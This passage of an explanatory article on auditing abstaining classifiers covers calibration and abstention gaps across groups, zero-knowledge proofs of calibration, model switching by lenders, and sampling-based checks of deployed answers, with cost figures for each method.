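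*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) sorts these causes by dividing an abstaining model's shortfall into five parts: unpredictability in the outcomes themselves (Bayes noise), the limits of the type of model, a confidence score that ranks inputs badly, the effects of limited data, and problems in deployment. The owner can reduce the last four, for instance by collecting more examples or using a better model. Bayes noise depends only on which information the owner collects. With the business accounts, the model can predict some of what looked like chance. The paper also warns that institutions may use uncertainty estimates to justify deferring on people they would prefer not to serve.

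### Accuracy and abstention rates by group

An auditor who wants to protect a group therefore needs to know the model's calibration, accuracy and abstention rate for that group. The abstention rate is the share of the group's members for whom the model gives no answer. To measure accuracy, the auditor should score the model's prediction for everyone, including the people on whom it would abstain. The next table compares five hypothetical explanations for how a model treats self-employed applicants when the threshold is 0.75.

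| Situation | Accuracy | Average confidence | Regional gap | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model with good data | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Low |
| Mirage with a positive epsilon | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | High |
| Mirage with epsilon at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | High |
| Too little data collected | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | High |
| Outcomes that nobody can predict | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | High |

The auditor can use calibration to distinguish only the second situation from the others. The third is recognizable by its accuracy of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The last two give the same results on every measure, and the auditor can tell them apart only with a better model or better data.

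The abstention rate is also the easiest of these measures to calculate, because it doesn't require loan outcomes. The auditor can calculate it across all applicants, including those who gave up during manual review and never received a loan.

Researchers have mainly studied unequal abstention that arises by accident. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested five image and text datasets and found that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the answered cases even fell as the model abstained more. Suppose a model is right about 12 of 20 people in a group, then abstains on eight people, including six it was right about. It is now right about six of the 12 people who still get an answer, so accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. This happens when a model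 is more confident in its mistakes about a group than in its correct predictions, for example because it relies on a pattern that holds for most people but not for that group.

*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proved that a condition called sufficiency can ensure that abstention improves performance for every group. Sufficiency means that the same score implies the same chance of each outcome regardless of a person's group. It does not require equal abstention rates, so the lender who discarded the business accounts could satisfy it and still send every self-employed applicant to manual review.

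*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so referring uncertain cases to people does not affect all groups equally. A high abstention rate for a minority is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but a good reason to ask what data the owner collected. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most evaluations check only broad protected groups and miss differences between smaller subgroups. It proposes that a model with little data on a small subgroup should fall back on the broader groups its members belong to, and abstain only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Under this rule, a lender could not turn away self-employed applicants merely because it had few of them in its records.

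## Whether the audited model is the one in use

Every measure so far requires the model's real confidence scores, and an auditor may not be able to get them. A lender that reports its own scores could invent them. If it reported 0.90 for the self-employed applicants whom the model gives 0.60, the gap between accuracy and confidence would disappear. Sending test applications to the lender's website doesn't solve the problem, because the lender controls the server and could return invented scores too. The auditor could run the model independently if the lender handed over a copy, but the lender would be giving away valuable property.

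### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that hidden information meets some condition without revealing the information. Here the lender is the prover, the auditor is the verifier and the model is the hidden information. The lender might claim that the model gives a certain application a confidence of 0.60. An honest lender can always convince the auditor of a true claim, but a lender has almost no chance of convincing the auditor of a false one, even by breaking the rules of the procedure. The auditor learns nothing about the model beyond whether the claim holds.

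The lender first has to commit to a model, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope. The auditor cannot read the contents, and the lender cannot swap them. In Confidential Guardian, the commitment consists of tags on numbers. For each hidden number $x$, the lender holds $x$ and a tag $M$, while the auditor holds two secret random keys, $K$ and $\Delta$, such that

$$M = K + \Delta x.$$

Suppose $x$ is 5, $K$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is 7, which makes the tag 38. To pretend that $x$ was 6, the lender would have to present a tag of 45, but without knowing $\Delta$ it can only guess. Real systems choose the keys from such a large range that a guess almost never succeeds.

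If two hidden numbers share the same $\Delta$, the sum of their tags is a valid tag for the sum of the numbers. Both sides can therefore add hidden numbers without exchanging messages, which suits a calibration check because its bin totals are sums. Multiplying two hidden numbers takes extra work, and a neural network does many multiplications.

### The protocol, step by step

Rabanser and colleagues combine these parts as follows:

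1. The lender commits to its model.
2. For each reference example, the lender commits to the input and the correct answer, then proves that the class probabilities it reports are the ones the committed model produces. The largest probability is the confidence. The probabilities themselves stay hidden.
3. The lender proves which bin the prediction belongs to. The bin number is the confidence multiplied by the number of bins and rounded down, so with ten bins a confidence of 0.55 goes into bin 5. The auditor does not see the number.
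4. The lender updates three hidden totals for that bin: the number of predictions, the sum of their confidences and the number that are right. A correct prediction at 0.55 adds 1, 0.55 and 1.
5. For each bin, the lender proves whether the difference between the last two totals is within alpha times the number of predictions. A hidden flag starts at 1 and changes to 0 if any bin fails.
6. The lender reveals the flag, which tells the auditor only whether the model passed.

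A single pass or fail reveals little, but an auditor could repeat the test, raising or lowering alpha after each result to halve the range of possible values for the largest bin error. Ten runs would determine that error to within about 0.001. This would help an auditor investigate a failure, but an owner who wants to keep the model's calibration private would have to limit the number of runs.

### What the proof covers

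The proof guarantees that the result comes from the committed model and that the lender has not falsified any total. It does not guarantee that the reference data cover the tampered region. An owner who has already seen the data can also prepare a model for them, a weakness that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates for audits of accuracy and fairness.

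The proof also does not show which model the lender uses for customers. Rabanser and colleagues write that it ties the confidence scores to the deployed model, but their protocol ends when the lender reveals the flag, and no customer takes part. A lender could commit to the untampered model, pass the audit and then use the tampered one for real customers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls this model switching.

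Luck and colleagues describe the standard remedy. The owner publishes the commitment, which the auditor may sign, and then gives each customer a proof that the committed model produced their answer.

For a model that abstains, the customer's proof has to cover the threshold as well as the prediction. A self-employed applicant sent to manual review needs proof that the committed model's confidence on their application was below 0.75. Otherwise the lender could keep the audited model and apply a stricter threshold to self-employed people.

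### What an audit costs

Rabanser and colleagues report the time and the amount of data exchanged for each reference example. The last two columns of the table are those figures multiplied by the number of examples in each reference dataset.

| Data | Examples | Time per example | Data per example | Time for the whole audit | Data for the whole audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 420 | 0.033 s | 441 KB | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB |
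| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 s | 1.27 GB | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | under 333 s | under 1.27 GB | under 39 days | under 13 TB |

A regulator could easily run the audits of the small tabular models. Audits of the image models need much more time and data transfer, and the figures for them are estimates, partly based on an existing proof system called Mystique. Rabanser and colleagues also simulated both parties on one laptop, so the times exclude network delay. Sending 6 TB over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than five days.

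The time an audit takes limits how precise it can be. That time grows in proportion to the number of examples, but chance errors shrink only with the square root of that number. Halving the chance error in each UTKFace bin would require four times as many portraits and take about 73 days. Luck and colleagues calculate how many fresh examples are needed to certify a model's accuracy for a whole population. With 10,000, an auditor can distinguish a model that meets an error limit from one that exceeds it by more than four percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a mistake either way. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 examples would take 70 minutes for the Credit model and 39 days for the UTKFace model.

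An auditor who already suspects a particular region needs much less data and proving time. By the earlier sample-size formula, 11 portraits of white men would give a 90% chance of detecting the main UTKFace attack, and the proofs would take about an hour. At an epsilon of 0.50, the gap is smaller, and the auditor would need about 350 portraits and 32 hours. The protocol can test the regional gap directly if the reference dataset contains only people from the region and the auditor sets the number of bins to one. Alpha must then be large enough to allow for chance in such a small sample. However, this audit cannot find tampering in any other region.

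Rabanser and colleagues suggest using smaller reference datasets or spreading the computation over several machines. Since each example has its own proof of prediction, 18 machines could finish most of the UTKFace work in about a day. But the auditor would have to pay for the computation again with every new version of the model.

### Faster proofs

Large models take longer to audit than small ones mostly because their predictions take longer to prove. Confidential Guardian allows that step to be swapped out, so a faster proof method would speed up the whole audit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys several systems that each save time by exploiting the structure of one kind of network, such as zkCNN for image classifiers and zkLLM for language models.

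*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a system called zkPyTorch proves one prediction of VGG-16, an image classifier, in 2.2 seconds. At that speed, the UTKFace audit would take about three hours instead of 18 days. This comparison is rough because the UTKFace model is a different network and the hardware may also differ. For Llama-3 8B, a language model, the reported time is 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), so an audit of 1,000 one-token answers would take about 42 hours.

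Adding processors does not always speed up a single proof. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, another system for language models, on a machine with 192 cores and found that proving time stopped falling beyond 16 threads. An auditor could still use the other cores by working on about 12 examples at once, if the machine has enough memory. Memory may be a constraint, since *Jolt Atlas* (2026) notes that a proof can need several gigabytes even for a modest model.

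Some fast systems do not suit this kind of audit. *Bionetta* (2025) requires the model's weights to be public, so it does not work for an owner who wants to keep them secret. Commercial services also lag behind the research. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs. It judges that the method still needs research and development because the overhead for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high.

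These systems prove that a model computed an output correctly. None of them measures calibration, so an auditor would still need the bin totals and the comparison with alpha from Confidential Guardian.

### Checking the answers customers receive

A lender with a small model could give every applicant a proof, since each would take less than half a second at the speed Rabanser and colleagues measured on Credit. For a large image classifier, Franzese and colleagues estimate about nine minutes per answer, which is too long for most services.

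Their system, OATH, instead checks a random sample of answers afterwards. The owner first commits to a model. When a customer sends a query, the customer and the owner each sign their part of the exchange. The customer then sends the auditor a cryptographic hash of the record. This short fingerprint hides the contents but would no longer match if the owner changed them. The process takes about a quarter of a second. Later, the auditor picks some of the answered queries at random, and the owner proves for each one that the answer came from the committed model and that the record matches the fingerprint. Because the auditor picks the sample after the owner has answered, the owner cannot cheat only on the queries that will escape the check.

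OATH measures group fairness, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. If cheating changes the measured difference by $\epsilon$ (unrelated to Mirage's epsilon) and the auditor checks $\nu$ answers from each group, the owner escapes detection with a probability of at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

With 3,800 answers from each group, a change of one percentage point would go undetected about five times in a billion, and a change of a quarter of a point about 0.9% of the time. Franzese and colleagues took about 83 minutes to check these 7,600 answers on a laptop, using logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

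The same kind of sampling could catch a lender that switches models to hide lowered confidence. Suppose the lender uses the audited model for everyone except the 2.16% of applicants in the Credit region. Each random check has a 2.16% chance of finding a switched answer, so about 140 checks would have a 95% chance of catching the lender. If the region held only 0.1% of applicants, the auditor would need about 3,000 checks. The signed record would have to include the confidence, or at least whether the model abstained.

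OATH relies on customers to send in their fingerprints. It assumes that customers do not collude with the owner and that the owner cannot create fake customers. If the lender discourages a potential applicant before they submit anything, there is no record to check.

A certificate based on live queries also covers the service's actual users. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, points out that a certificate based on a fixed dataset can fail when the population changes. But its certificate does not measure calibration either, and neither do the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues compared. Those schemes cover accuracy, fairness and differential privacy, which is a formal limit on what a model can reveal about the people in its training data.

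Extending OATH to abstention rates looks fairly simple, because the auditor could count automatic decisions in each group instead of approvals. Calibration is harder to certify this way because the auditor would need loan outcomes, which a lender gets only after borrowers repay or default.
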